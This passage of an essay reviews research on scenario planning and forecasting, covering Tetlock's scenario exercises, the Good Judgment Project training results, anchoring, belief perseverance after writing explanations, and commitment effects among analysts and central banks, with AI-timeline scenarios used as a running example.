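Few other studies have tested whether writing alternative scenarios makes predictions more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues found one earlier study in which it did, one in which it made predictions less accurate, and two in which it had no effect.

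### When the probabilities add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, also had some of them do scenario exercises. Econlib (2006) describes the results from his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined various ways that Canada might break up, or that Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

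Tetlock's experts made a more serious error than the Tel Aviv doctors. The experts contradicted themselves, whereas each doctor judged only one outcome.

It may look easy to fix by scaling the numbers down until they add up to 100%. But here is an invented case in which that doesn't undo the damage:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | After it, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 68% | 43% |
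| Breakup, first kind | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Breakup, second kind | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Breakup, third kind | 10% | 30% | 19% |

The expert's estimate of the chance of some kind of breakup has risen from 30% to 57% without any news from Canada. The probabilities now add up, but the forecast moved because three of the four outcomes had exciting stories and the fourth was the status quo continuing.

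According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the scenario exercises inflated foxes' probabilities more than hedgehogs'. Tetlock's foxes are open-minded people who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, and he usually found them more accurate than hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory. The exercises also inflated experts' probabilities more than those of people outside their specialty. The effect was larger when a scenario involved change than when it described the status quo, and it grew with more detail.

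When Tetlock's team pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts. Foxes tended to keep the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise, much like the last column of the table. Open-mindedness usually helps forecasters because it lets them notice evidence against their views, but in this exercise the foxes had imagined new possibilities without receiving any new evidence.

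It's less clear that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, while LeCompte calls the evidence for lower accuracy limited. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made a breakup seem likelier would appear to hurt accuracy, though the same exercise might have appeared to help if Canada had broken up. Two topics are too few to tell whether imagining change usually moves experts too far.

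Forecasters can protect themselves with fairly little effort. They can write down their probabilities before a scenario exercise, make their new probabilities afterward add up to 100%, and then ask what they learned that justifies each change. They will then at least know how much of a new forecast came from writing the story.

### A randomized test of scenario training

The best evidence for scenario thinking comes from an IARPA-sponsored intelligence forecasting tournament. Tetlock was on one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. In the tournament's first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, alone but with sight of others' forecasts, or in teams. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

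Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, which lay out what could happen at each stage. It didn't involve writing one vivid story. The training also warned people against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These mistakes include the ones Tetlock's experts had made.

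Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened (the base rate), to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to extend trends where that made sense. It also taught them to avoid overconfidence, looking only for supporting evidence, and neglecting base rates.

Scenario training improved accuracy over the year compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. Both differences were statistically significant. The average Brier scores below are for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

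| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Scenario training helped a little in the first week, when there was less news to go on, and not at all in the middle two weeks. In the first week, teams with scenario training scored 0.36, compared with 0.42 for untrained teams (lower scores are better). In the last week, they did slightly worse than untrained teams (0.24 against 0.22). Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

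They also checked whether training worked only because it made people forecast later or more often. Both kinds of training still predicted better scores after controlling for timing and frequency.

The warnings are a plausible reason why scenario training helped here when scenario exercises seem to have hurt Tetlock's experts. People who have just learned that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total 158%, and that forecasters predict too much change, can consider more futures without inflating the probability of all of them. But no group in the tournament practised scenario thinking without the warnings, so the experiment can't show which part of the training helped, and it may have been the warnings alone.

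The tournament's questions were also very different from those in a long-range scenario. They stayed open for an average of 102 days, and one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, so the same 45 minutes of training might not improve a forecast about AI in ten years. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock estimated that the training improved forecasts by about 10%, but he thought practice at forecasting mattered more in the long run.

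### Preparing for futures without giving them probabilities

Many scenario planners would say that most of these tests measure the wrong thing, because planners use scenarios to prepare. A company can benefit from preparing for a scenario that never happens.

Phadnis and colleagues' third workshop gives this some support. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible set money aside without choosing projects yet. Experts picked the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the scenarios and 50% afterwards, while the share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%. The change is probably sensible if the future is hard to predict, though flexibility has drawbacks. This workshop also lacked a control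 group.

Scenario planners who leave out probabilities can still mislead readers about them, because readers form their own estimates. Long-range projections of energy demand and carbon emissions have often given ranges that were too narrow. Detailed storylines can make this overconfidence worse by making it harder for readers to think of other routes to the same outcome. Readers can then mistake four memorable stories for the full range of possibilities, even if most of the probability lies outside them.

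*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment suggesting that several scenarios do correct the errors of one. During the coronavirus pandemic, participants worked through part of a standard scenario exercise about either further waves of the virus in the UK or the British housing market. They gave high and low values for extreme outcomes, such as the number of deaths. Some had to make the values extreme but still "probable", others "plausible", and others "surprising".

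Using the word "plausible" instead of "probable" made no significant difference, although planners often prefer it because they expect it to make people think more broadly. A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words in much the same way. "Surprising" did produce more extreme values. Using that word is an easy improvement for anyone who wants to avoid being caught unprepared, but a wider range is not automatically better, because a forecaster can always include the truth by giving a range too wide to be useful.

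Whether a planner needs probabilities depends on the decision. Some investments are worth making in nearly every scenario, and the agencies in the freight workshops could identify these without probabilities. Others pay off in only one scenario. Suppose a port can spend $100 million on an expansion that will bring in $300 million if trade booms and nothing otherwise. On average, the expansion makes money only if the chance of a boom is above one in three, so knowing that a boom is "plausible" isn't enough to decide whether to build.

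### Tying scenarios to questions with early answers

In 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners would write several scenarios, then identify events that would show fairly soon which one the world was moving toward. Forecasters would give probabilities for those events, and the organisers would score the forecasts as the outcomes became known. This method uses scenarios to find questions worth asking and adds the probabilities that scenarios usually lack.

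Suppose a forecaster has three scenarios for AI in programming and gives each a probability. The early question is whether a leading lab will stop hiring programmers by the end of 2028.

| Scenario | Probability now | Chance of a hiring stop in this scenario | Probability if hiring stops | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30% | 40% | 69% | 22% |
| Moderate progress | 50% | 10% | 29% | 54% |
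| Slow progress | 20% | 2% | 2% | 24% |

The forecast for the question itself is about 17% (12% + 5% + 0.4%), the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by the chance of a hiring stop in that scenario. Anyone can calculate its Brier score at the end of 2028. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. A hiring stop would more than double the fast scenario's probability from 30%, and the absence of one would lower it to 22%.

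The method needs questions whose answers differ between the scenarios. Asking whether AI companies will release more capable models by 2028 would not help, because the answer is almost certainly yes in all three.

Even well-chosen questions test only part of a scenario. The score at the end of 2028 would apply to the 17% forecast, but it wouldn't directly test the forecaster's belief that a hiring stop is four times as likely under fast progress as under moderate progress, which determines how much the answer should change their mind. A forecaster could do well on dozens of early questions and still be wrong about how those questions relate to the later ones. This combination is promising, but none of the experiments above tested it. Its practical advantage is that it makes forecasters state in advance what would change their minds, and by how much.

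## Does writing a scenario make the writer slower to revise?

Forecasters who say in advance what evidence would change their minds still have to revise their judgment when that evidence appears. Writing a scenario could make this harder, even if they never publish it.

Suppose a forecaster spends a winter on a story in which a leading AI lab stops hiring programmers in spring 2028. Spring 2028 comes, the lab is still hiring, and the forecaster moves the date only as far as that autumn. Several things could explain such a small revision:

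- The forecaster started from the old date and stayed too close to it. This is anchoring, and it could happen with a bare date and no story.
- The story still feels convincing. The forecaster can picture exactly why the lab would stop hiring, and the picture survives although the evidence behind it has weakened. This is belief perseverance.
- The forecaster had good grounds for expecting the change soon, and one missed season is weak evidence against them.

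Only the first two are mistakes. Suppose two people see evidence that is half as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should fall to 33%, while someone who starts at 90% should fall only to 82%. The second person may look stubborn, but both have revised correctly. Months of research on a scenario may well justify a stronger prior (the probability someone holds before seeing new evidence), so the size of an author's revisions is not enough to show whether the author is making a mistake. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who writes what.

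### Staying close to a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known anchoring experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

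*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, combines 2,601 results. People who saw a high number gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one. Publication bias was extensive, but the effect remained large after correcting for it. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, when people merely happened to see it, or when they had an incentive to be accurate. The wheel-of-fortune experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how strong anchoring usually is.

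A forecaster's own earlier date could be a fairly strong anchor, because it is neither random nor incidental. It's hard to say how strong, because researchers usually supply the numbers in anchoring studies. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered test with 1,968 people, also used supplied numbers, and found that the effect grew when the number was more extreme or people had other demands on their attention. An old forecast also contains information, unlike a random number, so some pull toward it is correct.

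Psychologists also disagree about how anchoring works. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from it. This disagreement matters more for how to correct anchoring than for whether it occurs, because advice to "adjust further" makes sense only if people adjust at all.

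### Keeping a belief after its evidence has gone

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford students case studies of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of risk taking. In half the booklets the successful man took risks and the other was cautious, and in the rest this was reversed. After the students had found the pattern, the researchers told most of them that the evidence was fictitious and that other students had seen the opposite. They then asked the students about their own beliefs about firefighters.

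In the first experiment, with 70 students, everyone who read the cases also wrote an explanation of the pattern. Learning that the evidence was fictitious weakened their beliefs only slightly, and the change wasn't statistically significant (F(1, 63) = 1.59). The two groups that had learned the truth still disagreed strongly with each other (F(1, 63) = 17.43).

The second experiment, with six groups of ten, tested whether the writing mattered. One question was how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option on new test items than unsuccessful ones. The answers, in percentage points, were:

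| What the students did | Saw risk taking succeed | Saw caution succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cases and never learned they were fictitious | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the truth | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Wrote nothing, then learned the truth | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Learning the truth reduced the gap by more than half for students who had written nothing, but by only about a sixth for those who had written an explanation. These proportions are rough because each group had ten people, though the effect of writing was significant across the three measures combined (F(1, 54) = 7.86).

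The kind of explanation people write may also matter. In the first experiment, some students gave a general reason, such as that saving lives in a fire requires a willingness to take risks. Others just restated the two men's answers. Those who gave a general reason held on to their belief more strongly after learning the truth. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Scenario authors nearly always give general reasons, because a story needs general causes to connect its events.

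Anderson and colleagues were cautious about calling this irrational. A fictitious case can remind someone of a good reason why risk taking helps, and that reason remains good after they learn the case was made up. This argument can justify any one student's belief, but it can't justify the beliefs of both groups, since they reached opposite conclusions about the same job.

Later work supports the finding about explaining. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, reused the firefighter materials with 307 people and found that imagining and explaining either relationship made people believe in it more. They also cite work by Craig Anderson in which the effect of explaining lasted at least a week. Hirt and Markman didn't repeat the step in which people learn that the evidence was fictitious, so their study replicates how the belief forms more than how it survives.

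### A story against a list of reasons

None of those students wrote a scenario about the future. In *Stickier priors* (2003), the marketing researcher Lisa Bolton compared scenarios with ordinary arguments in experiments on forecasts for new products.

In Study 1, 92 marketing students played business executives thinking about the future of internet shopping, which was then fairly new. Bolton randomly assigned them to four groups of 21 to 25 and asked two of the groups to write vivid stories. One had five minutes to write a best-case story in which internet shopping succeeds, then five minutes for a worst-case story in which it fails. The other wrote them in reverse order. The remaining two groups followed the same procedure but listed reasons for success and failure instead of writing stories.

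The order of the stories affected students' forecasts, even though everyone in the story groups wrote one for each side. Students who wrote the success story first were more favourable to internet shopping than those who wrote the failure story first. With lists the pattern reversed, and people favoured the side they wrote about second.

These tests ask whether order affected story writers and list writers differently:

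| Judgment | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Whether internet shopping would succeed or fail | χ² = 4.40 | .04 |
| How likely success and failure were | F(1, 87) = 8.13 | < .01 |
| Which products and services firms should sell online | F(1, 88) = 3.86 | .05 |
| Confidence in those launches | F(1, 86) = 3.40 | .07 |
| How various groups of people would feel about it | F(1, 87) = 6.48 | .01 |

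The five results agree, but they all come from the same 92 people, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be. The effects were small to moderate, and part of each result arose because the list writers favored their second list. The statistics are good evidence that stories and lists work differently, but weaker evidence about how firmly people hold to a first story when it isn't being compared with a list.

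Bolton then showed everyone a balanced set of arguments for and against internet shopping and asked them to make some of the judgments again. The first story's influence didn't shrink, and on market share it may have grown a little (p = .09), though Bolton called that result "far from conclusive".

Vividness seems to be part of the cause. In a smaller experiment, people who imagined electric cars succeeding were more optimistic than people who explained why electric cars might succeed (F(1, 43) = 7.35, p = .01), and they were still more optimistic after a week and some balanced reasoning. But Carroll's earlier election study found no difference between people who only imagined an outcome and people who also explained it, so the role of vividness is still uncertain.

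Bolton's students were slow to let go of the first story they wrote, but they weren't necessarily wrong about the products. Internet shopping succeeded, so a student who wrote the success story first and still leaned towards it ended up closer to the truth than one who clung to the failure story. Their forecasts were biased because they depended on the order of two writing tasks, and Bolton could detect that without knowing how the products would turn out.

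### Expecting to explain the forecast

Study 2 tested whether forecasters are more careful when they expect to have to justify how they reached a judgment, a condition called process accountability.

Bolton recruited 190 students to act as managers of new products and asked for their gut reaction to several ideas, including an electronic book. Some students then imagined and wrote about the electronic book's future success. Some were told, falsely, that "senior management", played by the experimenter, might interview them about their position at the end of the session. Others received both treatments or neither. Everyone then listed reasons for and against the product before making forecasts.

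Expecting an interview tended to make people more optimistic with a story and more conservative without one. The evidence for this reversal is borderline on two of the main measures, market share (F(1, 145) = 3.52, p = .06) and probability of success (F(1, 124) = 3.31, p = .07). It is stronger for how long the product would take to reach a million owners (F(1, 147) = 5.10, p = .03). The difference in time until launch was in the expected direction but not significant.

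Among people who wrote a story, expecting an interview raised the stated probability of success (p = .04) but had no effect on market-share forecasts. The market-share result came from the people without a story, who became slightly more cautious when they expected an interview (p = .11). So the claim that accountability makes a storyteller more optimistic depends heavily on one measure, the stated probability of success.

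Bolton's main analysis excluded 38 students whose gut reaction to electronic books was negative, because they would have struggled to write a success story. The probability analysis excluded 22 more, whose stated chances of success didn't rise over time as they logically should. Putting the 38 back, with their answers reversed, gave nearly the same p-values (.06 and .07), so the exclusions don't seem to have created the result. They do limit it to people who already liked the product, but those people are a reasonable match for scenario writers who describe a future they already expect.

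Bolton suggests that people who expected to justify themselves thought harder but no more even-handedly, and so came up with a story they found more convincing. This is plausible, though it made no detectable difference whether students heard about the interview before or after writing. Those who heard afterwards could no longer improve what they had written, only elaborate on it mentally. Nobody in Study 2 expected anyone to check the forecast against what happened. Electronic books also succeeded, so the optimists may again have been closer to the truth.

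### The date or the story?

Bolton's instructions for internet shopping didn't ask students to put a date or any other number in their stories, so anchoring on a number is unlikely to explain the persistence in Study 1. Someone who writes a dated scenario faces both problems, the lasting effect of the story and anchoring on the date. If the date is the main problem, working out a new forecast before looking up the old one should help.

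Study 4 gives this some support. Another 92 students forecast sales of a bracelet that warns parents when a child wanders off. The company's only earlier product, a home test kit for radon gas, had won either 2% or 50% of its market, which should have had little bearing on a product in a different category. Half the students first estimated the bracelet's market share, then estimated the parts of the problem, such as how many homeowners have children and how many of those parents would consider a monitoring system, and then gave a final forecast. The others started with the parts.

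The radon kit's success affected the final forecasts of students who had started with an overall guess, even after they had worked through the parts. It had no significant effect on students who hadn't started with a guess. The difference between the two procedures was significant for unit sales (p = .02) but not for market share (p = .09), and each group had only 10 to 12 people. Because the radon kit came with a sales figure, Bolton couldn't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of comparing the products.

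A forecaster with an old scenario could do the equivalent by making new estimates of how fast AI agents are improving, how much work they can finish alone, and how quickly companies adopt them, and only then comparing the year those estimates imply with the published one.

### Explaining a different outcome

Hirt and Markman are more hopeful about undoing a first explanation. In their firefighter study, people who explained one relationship and then a different one, in either order, ended up with the same beliefs as people who had explained nothing.

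Their last study used a real forecast. In May and June 1993 they recruited 115 baseball fans and gave them scouting reports on the seven teams in one division of the National League. They asked most of the fans to explain how the Montreal Expos could have won the division, and some of these fans then explained a win by a second team. The researchers asked participants to estimate the probability that the Expos would win and to predict the order in which the teams would finish.

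| Wins explained | Chance given to the Expos | Average predicted place of the Phillies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 2.6 |
| Expos only | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 3.3 |

Explaining how the Expos might win raised people's estimates of that probability by 23 percentage points, and explaining how a plausible rival might win removed most or all of the increase. Explaining how the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, might do so didn't reduce it. A forecaster who expects fast AI progress can't adequately consider alternatives by writing about a future they find absurd.

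The last column may contain the most relevant result in this literature for a forecaster who has to follow the news. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Fans who had explained only an Expos win tended to rank the Phillies third. Fans who had also explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs had written nothing about the Phillies, but they ranked them second on average, and often above the Expos. Thinking through one plausible alternative apparently made people notice another that was already happening.

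In Hirt and Markman's study of 548 students and an invented football match, even explaining two versions of the same team's victory, one narrow and one convincing, helped. The students still remembered more facts in that team's favour, but their predictions no longer leaned toward it. If this carries over to scenarios, an author might get some benefit from writing two endings to the same story, as in *AI 2027*. It may not, because Hirt and Markman asked for factors and reasons, not stories.

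That difference could also reconcile their results with Bolton's. Their participants' writing was closer to Bolton's lists, whose effect a second list could undo, than to Bolton's stories. Plausibility might explain some of the rest, since a story in which internet shopping fails may have felt forced to someone who had just written a vivid one in which it succeeds. It can't be the whole explanation, because the list writers had to argue for both outcomes too.

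### From student exercises to real authors

Most of Bolton's participants were undergraduates writing for a few minutes about something they had no stake in, but experience may not protect people much. In Study 3A, Bolton analysed answers from 141 people who had all played a business simulation before, including 67 MBA and executive MBA students. They received detailed market research on a new brand whose project was code-named "Diet Coke" or "New Coke", after a famous Coca-Cola success and a famous failure. The name contained no information about the brand, yet it affected whether they recommended a launch (χ² = 4.23, p = .04). The difference grew after Bolton prompted them to consider both products (χ² = 18.01, p < .01), perhaps because the prompt drew attention to a name they had partly ignored.

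Knowledge of the subject did help in Hirt and Markman's studies. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos lower odds (r = −.41). This is mildly reassuring about experts who write scenarios, since they know far more about their subject than these students knew about electronic books.

Bolton argues that real scenarios should have stronger effects than five-minute ones, because they can occupy a manager's thinking for much longer. This may be right, but an author who works for months can also look up data, hear objections and discover that a step doesn't work, all of which the experiments left out. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that writing *AI 2027* changed their minds about several possibilities.

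A larger gap is that Bolton's students never had to respond to decisive news. They wrote a second story and read a balanced set of arguments, and balanced arguments shouldn't move anyone far. The first story still influenced their judgment after they wrote an opposite one, but the study didn't test whether they would also resist revising after a missed date or a surprising product launch. The students also didn't publish forecasts or expect to be scored.

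Nobody seems to have repeated Bolton's comparison of stories and lists, and its p-values were so close to .05 that a larger repeat could easily find a smaller effect or none. Schoemaker's 1993 scenario result failed to replicate, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. In related work on managers who keep backing failing products, *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) distinguishes those who persist because they made the original decision from those who persist because an old belief distorts how they use new information. An equivalent test for scenarios would compare people who wrote a scenario with colleagues who had read it and come to believe it. If both groups were equally slow to revise, the act of writing would not explain the writers' slowness.

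## What changes when the forecast is public

A commitment effect is resistance to changing a position after taking it, especially in public. A forecaster who publishes a date may keep defending it even after privately losing faith in it, because changing it would be embarrassing. Very few studies compare people who recorded a judgment privately with people who recorded it for others to see.

### Wiped, unsigned and signed answers

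In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was easy to see, but on two thirds of the trials the student first learned that three other people, who were fake, had all chosen the same wrong line.

Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others had chosen. The results below are for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Each had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer.

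| What the student did first | Students | Wrong answers copied, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 13 | 5.9 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it after each trial | 11 | 3.9 |
| Wrote on unsigned paper and later threw it away | 11 | 1.4 |
| Wrote on signed paper and handed it in | 13 | 1.4 |

Writing down an answer that nobody else would ever see reduced copying by about a third. Writing it on paper reduced copying by about three quarters, and signing the paper made no further difference. Among students who sat face to face with the others, those who signed copied more wrong answers than those who didn't (2.5 against 1.7, p = .01), whereas one would expect them to copy fewer if signing strengthened their commitment.

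Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote on unsigned paper felt other people might see it anyway. If so, much of the paper's effect came from the feeling of being watched. But the sheet also kept a record of the student's answers, while the pad was blank after every trial, so the sheet may have just been a better reminder. The groups were too small to separate the two explanations.

Commitment made these students more accurate because the people they resisted were wrong. Publishing might help a forecaster in the same way, by making it harder to go along with a fashionable opinion, but it does harm when the forecaster resists good evidence.

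### Ignoring a useful hint

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested how commitment holds up against good evidence. They showed 54 people a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them up to €10 for accurately estimating how many it held. Twenty-eight of them wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter came over and recorded. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing.

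Everyone was then told, as a hint, that an earlier group's estimates had averaged 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. The 28 people who had already given an estimate could change it. For 23 of them, the hint was at least as close to the truth as their first estimate.

Many of those who had committed themselves barely changed their estimates. Only 28% ended within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of those who hadn't committed themselves. Their final estimates were also worse, by an average of 512 peas (p < .03), so they probably didn't keep their estimates because they had studied the bowl more carefully.

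Participants in this experiment both wrote down an estimate and showed it to someone, so it isn't clear which mattered. In 2011, Falk and Zimmermann stressed the wish to look consistent to others. In *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), they concluded instead that an internal desire to be consistent explains the effect well. On that account, a forecaster could ignore good evidence because of a scenario they never showed anyone.

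People can stick to even a casual answer. In another of their 2011 experiments, 32 people answered a survey question about how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity. When they later got the €15 and a real chance to donate, they gave €5.38 on average, and about two thirds gave exactly the amount they had named. Another 32 people, who had not been asked beforehand, gave €7.63 on average. The result suggests that forecasters might also find it hard to abandon an offhand remark about a date, although donating money is different from forecasting.

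### Why a revision can look like incompetence

Falk and Zimmermann also explain why someone might stick to an answer they no longer believe. In their model, skilled people know the right answer, while unskilled people have only unreliable clues. Skilled people never need to change their answers, so changing an answer shows a lack of skill.

Suppose an unskilled person gives an answer and then gets a clue pointing the other way. Sticking to the first answer pays if:

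share of people who are skilled × concern for reputation ≥ 1 − 2 × chance that the first answer is right

The left side is the reputation a person gains by sticking with the published forecast, and the right side is the expected accuracy they lose. The weight on reputation is relative to the weight on being right, which is set to 1.

Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled, and the new clue leaves the first answer with a 30% chance of being right. The right side is then 0.4, so anyone whose concern for reputation is at least 0.8 does better by sticking with the first answer. If the clue is stronger and leaves only a 10% chance, the threshold doubles to 1.6. Better evidence raises the threshold, but someone who cares enough about looking skilled will still stick with the first answer.

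Falk and Zimmermann tested the idea by having 64 people estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in two texts. Everyone knew that the number was the same in both. Each of 32 judges then chose between two of these people for a third task, seeing only how far apart each person's two estimates were. The judges earned more if the person they chose did the task well.

Three quarters of the judges picked the more consistent person, as the estimators had expected. The estimators' two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among 72 people who did the same task with no judges.

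The judges' rule would have worked well on the people who had no judges, because the more consistent people in that group were also more accurate (r = .43 between the gap and the total error). Among people who knew they would be judged, consistency had no detectable relation to accuracy. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) argue more generally in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* that people act consistently because others value it. For readers of forecasts, a record of steady predictions is least informative when forecasters know that readers admire steadiness.

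Participants in the letter task received no new evidence between their two estimates, so they had no good reason to change them. Falk and Zimmermann point out that when circumstances have clearly changed, sticking to an old view can look rigid or stupid. People who change their minds therefore take care to explain what changed. A forecaster who publishes the reasons for a revision along with the new date should do less harm to their reputation than one who publishes only the date.

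### Analysts who were wrong in public

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous story of people defending a failed public prediction, should no longer count as evidence for a commitment effect. In it, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter described a small group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the group became more convinced and began seeking converts. Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) used newly opened archives to show that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and gave up its beliefs soon after it, and that the researchers had interfered in events.

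Stock analysts at brokerage firms provide much better data. They publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and the companies announce the real figures each quarter. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) studied 6,202 analysts between 1990 and 2008. They looked at 130,499 cases in which an analyst forecast a company's annual earnings, saw a quarterly result, and then revised the forecast.

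They wanted to know what analysts do after making an unusual forecast that turns out to be wrong. Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share this quarter, one analyst expects $1.10, and the company earns $0.90. The outlier's forecast was higher than most colleagues' forecasts, and it was too high.

Analysts whose quarterly forecast had matched the consensus moved their forecast for the year by about 5.7 cents for every extra 10 cents of surprise. Analysts who had been one standard deviation on the wrong side of the consensus moved by about 3.8 cents, or a third less. Beshears and Milkman controlled for the size of each analyst's error and compared the same analyst's forecasts of the same company at different times, so the result isn't only due to some analysts being more stubborn than others. Experience made no significant difference.

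If outliers had a good reason to hold firm, such as private information about the company, holding firm should have made their forecasts for the year more accurate. Beshears and Milkman tested this by recalculating the forecasts without the extra stubbornness, and the recalculated forecasts were more accurate on average (p < .001). The outliers would have done best by responding slightly more to the news than their colleagues did.

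This is strong evidence that professionals can underreact after a public miss, despite frequent feedback and good pay. It's weaker evidence that publication is the cause, because every analyst in the data had published, and the comparison is between unusual forecasts and ordinary ones. Analysts with unusual forecasts may have put more work into them or may be anchored to more extreme numbers, and either could make them just as stubborn about a private forecast.

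### Central banks and their own forecasts

Some central banks publish forecasts of the interest rate they will set themselves. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand began in 1997 and Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, in 2005. Mirkov and Natvik (2016), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, asked whether these forecasts affect the rates the banks later choose.

In simplified form, they assumed that a bank chooses its rate like this:

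rate = (target + a × last quarter's rate + b × earlier forecast for this quarter) ÷ (1 + a + b)

The target is the appropriate rate given inflation and the state of the economy. A high *a* means the bank dislikes sudden changes, and a high *b* means it dislikes departing from its forecast. Suppose the target is 2.5%, last quarter's rate was 3%, the earlier forecast was 3.25%, and *a* is 1. The bank then sets a rate of 2.75% if *b* is 0 and about 2.92% if *b* is 1.

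Mirkov and Natvik found that *b* was above zero for both banks with all three methods of estimating the target. In September 2010, for example, New Zealand's rate was 3%, between the 2.5% given by one standard rule and the roughly 3.3% that the bank had forecast in June for a closely related market rate.

The old forecasts may have predicted the rate only because they contained information that the formula for the target left out. Mirkov and Natvik tested this using each bank's published estimate of the appropriate rate for the current quarter, which should include everything the bank has learned since its last forecast. If the old forecast mattered only for its information, it should not help predict the rate once this estimate is taken into account. The old forecast still helped, although one of the two tests for Norway was only marginally significant.

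Another possible explanation is that the banks were trying not to surprise financial markets. This is less likely because market expectations from the previous quarter had no effect on Norges Bank's rate before it published forecasts.

A central bank controls the interest rate it forecasts, and households and companies plan around that forecast. Sticking to it may therefore be a way of keeping a promise, which can be good policy even when a different rate would suit the economy slightly better that quarter. People who forecast the arrival of superhuman AI don't have this reason to stick to their forecasts, because they can't decide when it arrives.

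Of the forecasts made one to eight quarters earlier, only the most recent had any effect. Because the banks replace their forecasts several times a year, a policymaker may feel bound only by the latest one. Forecasters who regularly publish new numbers might also feel less bound by their old ones, though a famous scenario could remain their best-known statement however often they update it.

### What audiences think of people who change their minds

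The fear of looking foolish would matter less if audiences didn't mind revisions. Evidence on this conflicts.

In *Staying the Course* (2022), Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that people trusted decision makers more, and entrusted them with more money in an economic game, if they had stuck with a failing course of action rather than abandoned it. Those who stuck with it also proved more trustworthy in the game, so the observers' trust was justified, at least as a judgment of character.

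Experiments by McKenzie and Amin (2002), cited by Beshears and Milkman, suggest that people can see forecasters who make extreme predictions as more competent, even when the predictions turn out wrong.

But analysts' clients seem to dislike stubbornness. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* surveys clients and gives awards to about 380 analysts, and an award tends to come with higher pay. Beshears and Milkman found that analysts who more often held to a wrong, unusual forecast were less likely to win one. The effect was small. For a typical analyst with no previous award, a one-standard-deviation increase in this stubbornness lowered the chance of winning from 4.0% to 3.7%.

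Clients didn't seem to forgive stubbornness even when it had made the later forecast more accurate. The link with fewer awards was about as strong in those cases. Yet analysts whose forecasts had more often been on the wrong side of the consensus were, other things equal, more likely to win awards. Clients may like an analyst who takes a distinctive view and then admits that it was wrong. Beshears and Milkman call these analyses exploratory, and stubborn analysts may have had other faults that clients noticed.

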